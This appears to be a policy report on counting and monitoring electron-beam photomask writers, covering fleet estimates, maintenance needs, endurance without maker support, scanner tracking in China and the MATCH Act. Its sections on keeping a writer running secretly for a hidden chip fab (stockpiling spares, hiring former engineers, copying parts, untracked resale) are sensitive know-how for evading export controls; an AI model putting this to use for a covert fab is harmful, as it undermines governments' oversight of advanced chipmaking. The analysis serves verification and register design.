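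According to the filing, Guanshi bought its key equipment mainly from the United States, Japan, Germany and Sweden. The Swedish purchases suggest laser writers from Mycronic, and the Japanese purchases suggest electron-beam writers from NuFlare or JEOL. Guanshi plans to have five writers in total, including both types, and has budgeted 590 million yuan for these and five other production machines. Even if the other five machines cost nothing, the writers would average 118 million yuan each, or about 15 million euros at eight yuan to the euro. Most of them must therefore be laser writers, cheaper electron-beam models or used machines.

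Guanshi's sales figures also show how the output method can miss a machine. By the end of February 2026, the company had sold about 7 million yuan's worth of simple chrome masks written by electron beam, or roughly 380 masks at its average price of about 18,600 yuan. Writing them would take about 3,300 hours at the 2019 survey's average write time. That is a third of the hours one machine could have worked since trial production began in October 2024, so the output method would count this writer as a third of a machine. Low output is normal for a new mask shop, which spends months proving its quality to customers.

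Announced capacity is even less reliable, because converting plates directly into electron-beam writers would give too high a count. Guanshi expects its five writers to produce up to 13,500 plates a year, or 2,700 each, while the survey's average write time implies about 800. Many of Guanshi's plates will be simple ones that a laser can write quickly. Qingyi, a competitor, plans to make twice as many plates as Guanshi with less than a third of the equipment budget, because its masks are for older chips.

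Guanshi also notes that none of its listed competitors has disclosed its individual machines and their prices. Tenders could fill some of these gaps, because publicly funded buyers often have to announce what they bought and from whom. Customs statistics are less specific, because the international code for mask-making machines, 8486.40, also covers machines that assemble chips or move them around a factory. An analyst would have to pick out likely mask writers by price and country of origin, then match them to other evidence. For example, an expensive Japanese machine entering Ningbo's province in July 2024 would fit Guanshi's first electron-beam writer.

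Governments may already have better records. According to Guanshi, suppliers of key equipment examine a buyer's shareholders, staff, finances and technical ability, then send the file to their own government for review. They quote a price only after the buyer passes both checks, and delivery takes 18 to 48 months. If mask writers go through the same process, an exporting government would know about a planned purchase long before the machine arrived.

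### Old machines and the second-hand market

Some of the older shaped-beam writers are now reaching the end of their service lives. Hayashi said in 2024 that both makers of multi-beam writers were working on mid-range machines to replace them, and that advanced laser writers might take over some of their work. He did not say how old the shaped-beam writers were or what would happen to them after they were retired.

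An owner can scrap an old writer, strip it for parts, keep it as a spare or sell it. Scrapping removes the machine from the installed base, but a spare in storage is still part of it, even though it produces no masks. A sale leaves the world total unchanged and moves the machine to a new owner, perhaps in another country. If a dealer refurbishes the machine first, an analyst working from sales data may count it twice.

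Buyers have good reason to want used machines. A new electron-beam writer is expensive and can take years to arrive, and a shop that makes masks for older chips does not need the latest model. Guanshi points out that an owner who upgrades can sell the old machine, because a new writer for 28 nm masks can also make 45 nm masks and so take over all the work.

Even a small leak in this market would matter. Suppose mask shops retire 15 machines a year and one in ten goes to a buyer whom nobody records. After ten years, 15 machines would have dropped out of sight. (Both numbers are illustrative.)

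Most of the writers retiring today are probably too old to make 7 nm masks. NuFlare's model for those masks, the EBM-9500, came out after 2014. Assuming a service life of 15 years, machines of that class would start to retire around 2030. A register set up before then could record them while they were still with their first owners.

### The likely size of the fleet

The output method gives the low end of the range, 200 machines, if the eleven companies in the 2019 survey kept their writers busy for 90% of the year and nobody else owned any. The high end combines three other assumptions from the table, which together give about 395 machines: the writers were busy for 60% of the year, the respondents made 80% of the world's electron-beam masks, and the count left out the 6% of masks that failed.

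Mycronic's total of about 500 mask writers suggests that at most about 400 are electron-beam machines. If laser writers made the other 420,000 masks in the survey at under an hour each, about 60 laser writers would have been enough. Mask shops must own more than that, since Semiconductor Digest describes a cycle of replacement and expansion for lasers. Subtracting 100 laser writers from Mycronic's total leaves 400 electron-beam machines, and subtracting 200 leaves 300.

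The range is for 2019, and applying it to 2026 assumes that new machines have roughly balanced retirements since then. Assuming that IMS and NuFlare together have delivered an average of ten multi-beam writers a year since 2016, about 100 are now in use. Some of these replaced shaped-beam writers and others were additions, so the total could have risen or fallen.

The largest uncertainty is the number of machines that write few masks or none, such as spares, research tools and stored machines. A hidden fab could use one of these without disturbing the supply of masks to anyone else. The estimate is also far too wide to test whether a register is complete. If inspectors had found 300 writers, they could not use the estimate to tell whether they had found them all or were missing 100. They would need the makers' delivery records to know that.

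## What a mask writer needs from its maker

A mask writer that lost its maker's support would probably keep working for months, and possibly for years if its owner had stocked up on parts. Some parts wear out on a fairly regular schedule, others drift out of adjustment, and the electronics become obsolete. The owner's staff can do much of the upkeep, but a few parts come only from the maker, most importantly the blanking array that switches the beams in a multi-beam writer. A hidden fab needs only a few weeks on the machine to write a mask set, so cutting off service would stop the fab only if the writer failed quickly.

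### The electron source

The electron source needs replacing more often than any other major part. In many machines this source, or cathode, is a heated crystal of lanthanum hexaboride. JEOL's *JBX-3050MV Electron Beam Lithography System* lists this type of cathode for the company's shaped-beam mask writer.

The crystal slowly evaporates. The patent *High-brightness lanthanum hexaboride cathode and method for manufacturing of cathode* reports a loss of several micrometres per 100 hours at typical operating temperatures of roughly 1,380 to 1,630 °C. At 3 micrometres per 100 hours, a crystal kept hot all year would lose about a quarter of a millimetre. Eventually the tip loses its shape and the cathode is no longer usable. A hotter cathode gives a brighter beam but evaporates faster, so makers accept a shorter lifetime in exchange for faster writing.

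Published lifetimes for electron sources are mostly between six months and a year. Ladd Research, a microscope parts supplier, sells a lanthanum hexaboride cathode from the American company Kimball Physics that regularly lasts more than six months of continuous use in electron microscopes. In its specification for a research electron-beam machine, Tsinghua University in Beijing asked for a different type of source that would last at least 6,000 hours, or about eight months. NuFlare reported in 2023 that the new source for its multi-beam writers had reached a lifetime of one year.

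Changing the cathode is routine work. In a conventional gun, engineers have to let air into the vacuum, fit the new cathode and pump the air out again. *Turret-type electron gun for EBM-8000* (Miyamoto, Kendall and Saito, 2013) describes a NuFlare gun whose cathode can be changed without breaking the vacuum, which cuts the downtime by 80%. The new cathode's current must then fluctuate by no more than 0.1%, because the current sets the dose and the dose affects the width of every line on the mask.

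Cathodes are small, so an owner could easily stockpile them, and could buy some from other suppliers. Kimball Physics sells its cathode for electron lithography as well as for microscopes. A substitute would have to fit the gun and closely match the original beam, which is more realistic for an older shaped-beam writer than for a multi-beam one. The source in a multi-beam writer has to supply every beam evenly, and NuFlare designed its own source to do this.

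### Apertures and the blanking array

The shaping aperture plates in a shaped-beam writer have no circuits, and their main problem is contamination. The beam turns traces of gas in the vacuum into a thin deposit on the plates, which can pick up electric charge and push the beam off course. Staff can clean or replace the plates. The makers do not publish how often this work is needed. A well-equipped microfabrication laboratory could probably make new plates.

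A blanking array is much harder to replace. It is a chip with a driver circuit for every beam, and radiation gradually damages those circuits. When electrons at 50 keV hit the plate above the array, they produce X-rays that can harm the transistors below. IMS largely avoids this problem because its electrons pass through the array at low energy. NuFlare uses a faster beam because it is less sensitive to electrical disturbances, and designs the array to withstand the radiation.

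IMS has reported that its arrays last more than 2.5 years on average across all its machines, and that individual arrays have passed 5.5 years. It gave about one year for the arrays of its competitor NuFlare. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because NuFlare's 2023 paper describes about one year of stable operation at customers' sites and does not say that the arrays then failed. NuFlare had released the MBM-2000 only in 2021, so the company had little time by then to demonstrate a longer life.

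The IMS average may also understate how long an array can physically last. IMS uses predictive maintenance, which normally means replacing a part before it fails. If the average includes arrays that IMS replaced early, or arrays that were still working when IMS calculated it, an owner who ran arrays to failure would get more than 2.5 years from them on average.

No newer lifetime figure is public for either maker's array. NuFlare has since redesigned its array for the MBM-3000 (Yasuda et al.), so the one-year figure for the earlier machines may not apply to the new array.

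### Deflectors, vacuum and stage

The deflectors have no moving parts, but like the apertures, they collect deposits that charge up and shift the beam. NuFlare corrects for this drift in software and plans to improve the correction in future models.

High-speed amplifiers supply the deflectors' voltages. Placing a shot within 1 nm anywhere across an 81-micrometre strip requires a voltage correct to about one part in 81,000. An amplifier that drifts slightly can therefore ruin a mask while the machine appears to work normally. The owner can swap a faulty circuit board for a spare, and electronics suppliers sell many of the components. But the complete boards are the maker's own design, and if a component goes out of production, someone may have to redesign the board.

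Most of the vacuum system is easier to maintain without the maker. The Tsinghua specification calls for dry, turbomolecular and ion pumps. Many kinds of laboratories and factories use these pumps, so an owner can buy them, along with gauges and seals, from industrial suppliers.

Electron microscopes, which use similar hardware, give a rough idea of the maintenance schedule. According to a Hitachi microscope parts list reproduced on ManualsOnline, the pump oil needs changing every six months, the vacuum gauge every three years and the stage motors every two to four years, while the electron emitter lasts two years. A mask writer's stage gets much heavier use than a microscope's, travelling about 160 metres in a single pass over a 100 × 130 mm pattern, or more than 100 km a year at 700 masks.

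Staff can probably replace motors and cables on the stage. Repairing the bearings or the laser system that measures the stage's position takes more specialised skill, because small errors there shift the whole pattern. Even the maker may depend on another company for the stage. IMS's newest writer, for example, has an air-bearing stage from JEOL.

### Computers, software and calibration

The software that prepares the data, controls the beam and corrects known errors doesn't need constant updates. An owner who keeps making the same kind of mask can go on using the version that already works. Old computers cause more trouble, because a replacement may not run the old software or fit the old circuit boards.

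A mask writer needs continual calibration. It regularly checks its beam against reference marks and corrects any drift. From time to time, staff write a test plate, measure it on a separate machine and enter the errors as corrections for later masks. NuFlare's writers correct for electrons scattering in the plate, electric charge building up on the resist and the glass expanding as it warms. To find the correction for charging, NuFlare writes a test pattern with eight pads of different densities and measures how far the marks around them have moved.

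The owner's staff can do most of this calibration if they have a good measuring machine. Guanshi, the Chinese company building a mask shop in Ningbo, describes tuning its data-preparation software to match the settings of its electron-beam writer. A new resist or a new type of blank requires fresh measurements, so an owner who sticks to one process has less to recalibrate.

The difficult calibrations come after a major repair. A new blanking array or source changes the beams slightly, and someone has to measure and correct these changes before the machine can write accurate masks again. NuFlare specifies a position error of no more than 1.3 nm across a plate for the MBM-2000PLUS. The procedures and diagnostic software for this work may be available only to the maker's engineers, and how much customers receive is not publicly known.

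### What a service contract covers

The maker's work begins with installation, which Guanshi's equipment prices include. Trial production at the Ningbo shop began about three months after its first electron-beam writer arrived. At the end of 2025, three of the shop's 31 imported machines had not yet passed their acceptance tests, in which the buyer checks that a machine meets its specification.

After that, a service contract typically covers scheduled visits, repairs, spare parts and software updates. The terms for mask writers are private, but Guanshi's financial plan sets aside 4% of the equipment's value each year for repairs across the whole plant, or about 58 million yuan. At the same rate, a writer costing 50 million euros would need 2 million euros a year. This is a rough guide, because the plan applies one percentage to every machine, and a writer may well need a higher percentage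 than a simple cleaning machine.

The table separates work that trained staff could do from work that probably needs the maker. This division is a judgement based on how the parts are built, because the makers do not publish such a list.

| Part | Owner's staff, with training | Probably the maker only |
|---|---|---|
| Electron source | Change cathodes, readjust the beam | Build sources for multi-beam writers, repair the high-voltage supply |
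| Shaping apertures | Clean and replace plates | Realign the column after major work |
| Blanking array | Possibly fit a spare | Build new arrays, diagnose faulty circuits |
| Deflectors and amplifiers | Swap circuit boards, check for drift | Redesign boards when components go out of production |
| Vacuum system | Replace pumps, gauges, seals and oil | Rebuild custom chambers |
| Stage | Replace motors and cables | Restore the bearings and position measurement to full accuracy |
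| Computers and software | Back up software, replace discs, run calibrations | Fix faults in the control software |

An owner preparing to lose service could learn to do some of the jobs in the right-hand column itself, by asking for extra training or by watching the maker's engineers at work while the contract lasts.

### How long a stock of spares would last

A simple formula gives the endurance of any part that wears out:

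**endurance = (one installed part + spares) × lifetime of one part**

A writer with one installed blanking array and three spares could run for about ten years if each array lasts 2.5 years, and for four years if each lasts one. This assumes that the spares don't degrade in storage and that nothing else fails. The last column uses the earlier estimate of ten 70-mask sets a year at full use.

| Lifetime of one array | Endurance with three spares | Mask sets at full use |
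|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years | 40 |
| 2.5 years | 10 years | 100 |
| 5.5 years | 22 years | 220 |

The last row is optimistic because it is based on every array lasting as long as IMS's best ones. Bad luck could also shorten the times in the other two rows. If arrays fail at random, four arrays with an average lifetime of 2.5 years have about a one-in-seven chance of lasting less than five years in total.

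The part that runs out first limits how long the machine can run. An owner with four arrays that last 2.5 years each and four electron sources that last one year each could run the writer for only four years. To run it for the ten years that the arrays would last, the owner would need ten sources and enough spare amplifiers, pumps and stage parts.

However, few hidden fabs would run a writer full-time. Writing two mask sets a year would take about ten weeks. If an array wears only while the beam is on, one that lasts a year in full-time use would last about five years at this rate. A fab with one array and no spares could therefore write ten mask sets.

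Using a mask writer less does not make every part last proportionally longer, because seals and electronic components age even when the machine is off. Kimball Physics notes that keeping its cathode at full temperature makes the gun more stable, so switching a writer on and off could make the beam harder to control. An owner might have to leave parts of the machine running between mask sets and accept the wear.

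### Machines that have lost support

The fabrication facility at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) decided to replace its electron-beam machine, a JEOL JBX-6300FS, after declining performance and long periods of downtime caused by obsolete parts, according to HKUST NFF's *New Equipment and Process Capabilities*. It expected the new machine, from the German-Dutch company Raith, at the end of 2026.

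This was a research machine, not a production mask writer, and a university has less money for spares than a chipmaker or a government. Still, the case suggests that a mask writer might decline gradually. The machine became less accurate and spent more time out of order, but it did not stop for good when the first part became unavailable. JEOL is still in business, so an owner can run short of parts even when the maker has not withdrawn its support.

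Commercial mask shops have more experience of running equipment without its maker's support. In 2018, Semiconductor Engineering's *Wanted mask tools for mature nodes* reported that spare parts for older mask-making equipment were often hard to find. Some equipment makers had stopped supporting their old machines and others had gone out of business, so the mask shops had to maintain the machines themselves. Franklin Kalk of the mask maker Toppan expected a shortage of older mask writers through 2022.

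In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Harry Levinson said many mask shops were still using equipment they had paid off decades earlier, although it was reaching the end of its life. The same publication's *Photomask shortages grow at mature nodes* reported in 2022 that much of the older mask-making equipment was becoming obsolete, and that Toppan thought replacing it could cost the industry $1 billion to $2 billion over the following decade.

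The shops had a financial reason to keep it running. Levinson estimated that a $20 million replacement, paid off over five years, would add about $500 an hour to the cost of making masks, or $5,000 for a mask that takes ten hours. Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask/Lithography Issues For Mature Nodes* also describes the old machines as nearly free to operate, although some spare parts are scarce.

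These reports cover several kinds of equipment, including laser writers, and concern masks for older chips. They show that mask shops can keep old machines in production with little help from the makers, but they do not show that anyone has done so with a recent multi-beam writer.

Older shaped-beam writers are probably easier to keep running because they have no blanking array, and some use cathodes of a material that independent companies also supply. Mask shops have also had years to learn how these machines fail, and they can take parts from retired ones. The masks they write also tolerate larger errors. JEOL specifies a position accuracy of 10 nm for the JBX-3050MV, which makes masks for the 45 nm to 32 nm generations.

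The advantage is smaller for the shaped-beam writers that matter most to a hidden AI chip fab. NuFlare's EBM-9500 needs a brighter source and tighter tolerances than its predecessors, and fewer retired machines are available for parts.

### Running a writer without its maker

A mask writer might stop working soon after losing its maker's support, because many things have to work at once. A fault in one custom circuit board can halt the machine, and the owner may be unable to find it without the maker's diagnostic tools. Even a writer that still runs may be too inaccurate for advanced masks. These are serious problems, but an owner who expected them could prepare.

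Spare parts offer the most protection, since the owner can buy them while the maker still provides service. Normal mask shops also have reason to prepare for breakdowns. Guanshi enlarged its equipment budget partly to add lithography, measuring and inspection machines, so that an unexpected failure would not delay its customers' orders. A state could go further and buy a second writer to strip for boards and stage components that are hard to buy separately, although worn parts from a used machine might not last long.

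Independent engineers could do some of the maker's work, because people who have spent years in mask shops know how to calibrate writers and diagnose bad masks. One of Guanshi's managers, for example, has more than 35 years of experience and has helped build five mask shops. Former employees of the makers would be even more useful because they know the machines' internal design. A few such people might be enough for one machine.

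Copying parts is slower. A machine shop can make brackets and vacuum fittings, and an electronics laboratory could probably reproduce an amplifier board with time and a working example. The blanking array would be the hardest part to copy, but a hidden fab would have an advantage because it could make chips itself, and NuFlare builds its array with conventional chip-making and micromachining methods. A state would still need to work out the design, make a very large number of tiny electrodes without defects and protect the circuits from radiation. That could easily take years, so copying would help a long-running programme more than one that needed a replacement quickly.

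Loss of accuracy is harder to prevent, and it would affect the most critical masks first. If the MBM-2000PLUS's position error grew from 1.3 nm to 10 nm, the machine would be no more accurate than JEOL's older writer. It could still make masks for many older chips, but not for the critical layers of a 7 nm-class processor. Mask shops already use software on ageing equipment to cancel errors that repeat from plate to plate, but software can't cancel random errors, such as noise from a failing amplifier.

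The table shows how much the result depends on the fab's goal. It gives the chance of finishing a 70-mask set in five weeks and the chance of getting through a full year, for three illustrative fault rates. The calculation assumes that faults only the maker can repair happen at random and that the owner cannot work around them.

| Average time between such faults | Chance of finishing one mask set | Chance of running for a full year |
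|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 32% | Almost none |
| 6 months | 83% | 14% |
| 2 years | 95% | 61% |

If these faults came every six months on average, the writer would be unreliable for continuous production but would probably finish one complete mask set. If it had to write only 25 critical masks, which takes about two weeks, its chance of finishing would rise to 93%. Spare parts and outside engineers would improve these odds.

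## How far lithography scanners are tracked today

Governments watch lithography scanners more closely than almost any other chip-making machine, so scanner tracking is the obvious model for monitoring mask writers, but it has gaps. ASML knows where it delivered its scanners, and a few governments have licence files on some of them, but there appears to be no international register. Outsiders can only estimate how many scanners China has, and no foreign government appears to check regularly whether they are still where ASML installed them.

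### What ASML knows about its machines

ASML has the best records because it keeps servicing scanners after selling them. Its engineers install the machines, and customers then pay for maintenance, spare parts and upgrades. This business brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. ASML learns where a machine is and what condition it is in at every repair visit.

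Little of this information becomes public. ASML publishes how many scanners of each type it sells worldwide and what share of its sales goes to China, but it doesn't list individual machines. Executives occasionally give a total, as when the head of ASML's China business told TMTPost (2023) that the company had almost 1,400 machines installed in the country.

A government can get more data by asking manufacturers. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked five leading makers of chip-making equipment (ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron) for data on their sales to China, and all five cooperated. The committee's report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, identifies major Chinese customers and gives the share of ASML's scanners that went to China. However, the committee did not verify the companies' data, and it did not ask any company that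 makes mask writers.

ASML's knowledge of a scanner can go out of date if the owner sells it, stops paying for service or hires someone else to repair it.

### What export licences record

The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV scanner to China. It blocked the first sale at the last minute in 2019, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to immersion scanners, the most advanced DUV machines, which have a film of water between the lens and the wafer and can print finer features than dry scanners.

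In September 2023 the Dutch government began to require export licences for the NXT:2000i and more capable immersion scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. A year later it added the NXT:1980i, an older model that can make 7 nm-class chips. China can still import that model with Dutch permission, as AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes.

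A licence application normally names the buyer, the destination and the item. The Dutch government should therefore have a file on nearly every immersion scanner that ASML has shipped to China since late 2024. But a licence describes a planned sale, so it doesn't prove that the machine arrived. Nobody has to update the file if the owner later moves the machine.

US export licence data is similarly hard to turn into a list of machines. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to export to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, or its affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110, denied 22, returned 32 without a decision and left 32 pending. The data that the House Select Committee on the CCP received did not specify which items the approved licences covered, so even someone with access to that data could not have used it to count machines.

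The movement of scanners within China is a larger gap. The United States required a licence for the NXT:1980i only if it was going to certain advanced fabs. Chinese companies nearly tripled their orders for it between 2023 and 2024, purportedly for fabs that make older chips. Nothing physically prevents an owner from moving the machine to an advanced production line. A group of House members argued in a letter to the administration that governments can verify little once equipment has entered the country, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (2026).

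The committee recommended that exporters notify the Commerce Department of their sales and fit machines with location-tracking technology. These measures would be unnecessary if governments already tracked scanners' locations. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for export controls, does not track them either. Its 42 member countries coordinate which goods they control, but each issues its own licences.

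Mask writers probably generate similar licence files. Category 3B001 of the American control list, which covers much of the most advanced chip-making equipment, has long included electron-beam machines specially designed to make masks. Japan and Austria belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement and use similar lists. An application to export a NuFlare writer from Japan would therefore give the Japanese government the buyer, site and model. But a sale within Japan needs no export licence, so it would leave no licence file. The same is generally true of a delivery from Austria to another EU country, such as an IMS machine bound for Dresden.

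### Counting scanners in China from outside

Published counts differ partly because "DUV" covers several generations of machine. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* explains that the term includes two kinds of dry scanner as well as immersion scanners. The first DUV machine, which Nikon released in 1988, could initially print features no smaller than 500 nm. A count of all DUV machines therefore includes many that are useless for AI processors.

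In December 2026, the Hindustan Times reported an estimate that Chinese fabs had 340 or more DUV machines, more than double the number in late 2023. The article does not name the source, but it is probably the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. Tom's Hardware reports that CTS counted 343 immersion scanners that Chinese chipmakers imported from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. CTS's yearly estimates also fit the reported growth, with about 90 scanners arriving in 2024 and 89 in 2025, which leaves at most 164 for the years before.

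If so, all 340 machines are immersion scanners from one maker. The count excludes dry scanners, Nikon's machines and any scanners in foreign-owned fabs in China. The table shows how much the count depends on the definition.

| Number of machines | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 1,400 | November 2023 | All ASML machines installed in China |
| 343 | Early 2026 | ASML immersion scanners that Chinese chipmakers have imported since 2012 |
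| "Several hundred" | April 2026 | DUV machines in China |
| At least 340 | December 2026 | Described as DUV machines, but probably immersion scanners only |

The third row comes from AEI's *The Lithography Loophole*, a report by an American think tank that argues for tighter controls.

One part of the CTS count matches official data. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that 70% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in its 2024 financial year went to China, up from 26% two years earlier. ASML sold 129 that year, so about 90 went to China, which is also the CTS figure. This may not be independent confirmation, because CTS could have calculated its number from the committee's percentage. The committee's figure also appears to include foreign-owned fabs, which CTS leaves out, so the two should match only if those fabs bought almost no immersion scanners that year.

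CTS counts 270 NXT:1980i scanners, 22 NXT:2050i scanners and six NXT:2000i scanners. These add up to 298, but the same article gives a total of 296 advanced scanners. The remaining 45 or so are presumably older immersion models.

The number of machines delivered also differs from the number working. Nobody outside China has published how many of the 343 still run. Some may be in storage or used for parts, while second-hand purchases could raise the number working. News reports can easily confuse the two figures. In October 2026, for example, IO+ wrote that more than 300 machines were thought to be running.

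Some published numbers are mistakes. Tom's Hardware corrected the headline of *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) because a translation error had turned ASML's worldwide production target of 600 tools a year into a forecast for China.

These problems arise even though several governments and think tanks study the scanners closely and one company makes almost all of them. A 5% error in the CTS count would be 17 scanners, enough to equip a small fab. Mask writers attract far less attention, and their makers publish less about them.

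### Parts, upgrades and home-made scanners

A list of whole machines can also miss upgrades to their parts. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, several advanced Chinese fabs have upgraded ASML scanners with parts that were reverse-engineered or bought on the grey market. A register might give the correct address and model name for such a scanner but still understate what it can do.

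Parts from one scanner can also end up in another machine. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV scanner, a type of machine that no Chinese company had been able to buy. They reportedly reverse-engineered ASML's technology and used parts from older ASML machines. If the report is right, useful components reached China even though the export ban kept out every complete EUV scanner.

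The prototype raises concerns about access to components, but it had not yet produced any chips by mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. A fab needs a scanner that runs almost continuously, and finding spares for several production machines is much harder than collecting parts for one experimental machine.

China is also starting to make its own immersion scanners. CNA's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* describes a report in The Information that a state-backed company in Shanghai would produce about five in 2026 and around 20 in 2027. The analysts CNA interviewed were cautious, because earlier reports like this had proved false and a delivered machine may take a long time to become reliable. If production grows, ASML's and Nikon's delivery records will cover a shrinking share of China's scanners.

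A register of mask writers could have the same gaps. An owner could remove a blanking array from a registered writer and install it in an unregistered one, or upgrade an old shaped-beam machine with better amplifiers. The register would need to cover both the machines and the parts that are hardest to replace.

### Who may service scanners in China

Since 2022, American rules have required US citizens and companies to get a licence to support Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, including by servicing machines that are already there. The rules most directly affect American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

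Dutch and Japanese companies have more freedom. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that no American ally had imposed a comparable ban on supplying tools and services to restricted Chinese companies. ASML can therefore still service many scanners in China, although newer Dutch restrictions have narrowed which machines it may repair or upgrade. One of the seven repair centres highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in Beijing.

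ASML also needs American permission for some items it ships through its US operations. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, that the committee links to Huawei. The Commerce Department had approved none of the applications the committee reviewed. But most of ASML's exports leave from the Netherlands and need no American licence, so the lack of approval did not cut the two chipmakers off.

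### The MATCH Act

Members of both houses of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would press allies to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing chip-making equipment in China and, if they refused, would let the United States impose its own rules on their companies.

The original bill named five Chinese companies, SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, and gave allies 150 days to comply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The latest House text was an amendment to the annual defence bill in June. Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out the following steps:

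- Within 90 days, and then every year, US agencies identify the "chokepoint" equipment that China and other countries of concern cannot yet make in volume at comparable quality. They also identify the fabs that need special restrictions.
- American diplomats ask allied countries to match US controls on both.
- After 240 days, the agencies report whether the allies have complied. The Commerce Secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
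- If an ally has not complied, the Commerce Department applies American controls to that country's exports. It also requires a licence for servicing any covered machine in the restricted fabs, and the text expects officials to deny most applications.

The whole section would expire after five years. It also exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run.

The Senate version instead gives allies 150 days and allows an extension of up to 90 days, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The final bill could follow either version or combine them.

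The House text defines servicing broadly, as work done in person or remotely, including calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance. The rule would therefore cover ASML guiding a Chinese engineer through a repair by telephone.

The amendment doesn't name mask writers, but it probably covers them, because its minimum list of chokepoint equipment includes everything in category 3B001. The annual review could also add them. The servicing rule would cover a mask writer inside a restricted fab either way, because it applies to nearly any machine that contains American technology or chips made with that technology. A mask writer in an independent Chinese mask shop would be covered only if it counted as chokepoint equipment.

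Coverage of spare parts is less certain. An earlier version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026), automatically included software, subsystems and parts that already needed a licence and would normally be refused one. The June text dropped this passage but still includes the components in 3B001, so its effect on a replacement blanking array would depend on the details of that category and on the annual review.

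Neither House text creates a register or requires the agencies to list individual machines. The agencies would have to send Congress lists of equipment types, restricted fabs and the companies that own those fabs, but they could keep the lists confidential. Licence applications for repairs could reveal where some machines are, but if officials refuse nearly all the applications, the makers' engineers will stop visiting and officials will stop getting that information.

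In early December 2026, Congress was deciding whether to attach the act to the defence bill, which almost always passes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in April, but by late July the full House had not voted on it. In November, the chairmen of three House committees called for Congress to pass the act through the defence bill, and the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, expected that to happen.

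The bill's sponsors argue that current rules are too easy to evade. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports their concern that Chinese companies buy machines for older fabs and later move them to advanced ones. Restricting whole companies would remove the need to know which fab a machine was in. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the CCP, also argues that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market.

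The Dutch government objects mainly to American control over Dutch exports. It calls the MATCH Act's provisions that reach beyond US borders unacceptable and prefers to decide licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15% and its operating income by 16 to 17%.

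Dassen also argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in saying so, but some outsiders agree. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told CNA that withdrawing ASML's engineers would give Chinese efforts a "huge shot in the arm". Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist, predicts that ASML's machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese scanner company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the scanners apart.

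The evidence doesn't settle this dispute. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chip-making equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. That period includes most of the American restrictions, but China had already set a goal by 2015, before the restrictions began, of making its own lithography machines, so some of the growth would probably have happened without them.

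It is also uncertain how quickly a servicing ban would hurt production. IO+ reports, without saying who made the estimate, that the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. That decline would be a serious problem for a commercial fab, but a mask writer could finish several mask sets in that time.

### Scanners and mask writers compared

The harm from one missing scanner depends on how many chips it can make. ASML rates one version of the NXT:1980i at about 275 wafers an hour, and WikiChip Fuse estimates that a 7 nm-class process needs 87 masks. At one exposure per mask, a scanner working 7,000 hours a year could print about 22,000 wafers, or 1.1 million processors at the earlier illustrative figure of 50 good ones per wafer. Industry insiders quoted in the Hindustan Times put the yield of China's DUV-only process at about 40%, half the usual level, which would cut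 the total to about 550,000. Real output would be lower still, because scanners rarely run at their rated speed.

At ten hours per mask, one mask writer could make eight 87-mask sets in the same year. If each set lasted for 10,000 wafers, the eight sets could print 80,000 wafers, enough to keep three or four such scanners busy.

The table compares the machines. Sales figures are from Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, size descriptions are rough, and the last row is an illustrative calculation based on rated speeds.

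| | EUV scanners | Immersion DUV scanners | Electron-beam mask writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 48 shipped in 2025 | 131 shipped by ASML in 2025 | Probably 200 to 400 worldwide |
| Makers | ASML | ASML, Nikon, Chinese newcomers | NuFlare, JEOL, IMS |
| Home states | Netherlands | Netherlands, Japan, China | Japan, Austria |
| Size | About as big as a bus | Room-sized, with a separate laser | Room-sized, with racks of electronics |
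| Output per machine | At least 160 wafers an hour | About 275 wafers an hour | About 700 masks a year |
| Need for service | Frequent | Yields may fall after 12 to 18 months without it | May run for months or years without it |
| Harm from one missing unit | EUV layers for about 75,000 wafers a year | About 550,000 processors a year | Masks for about eight designs a year |

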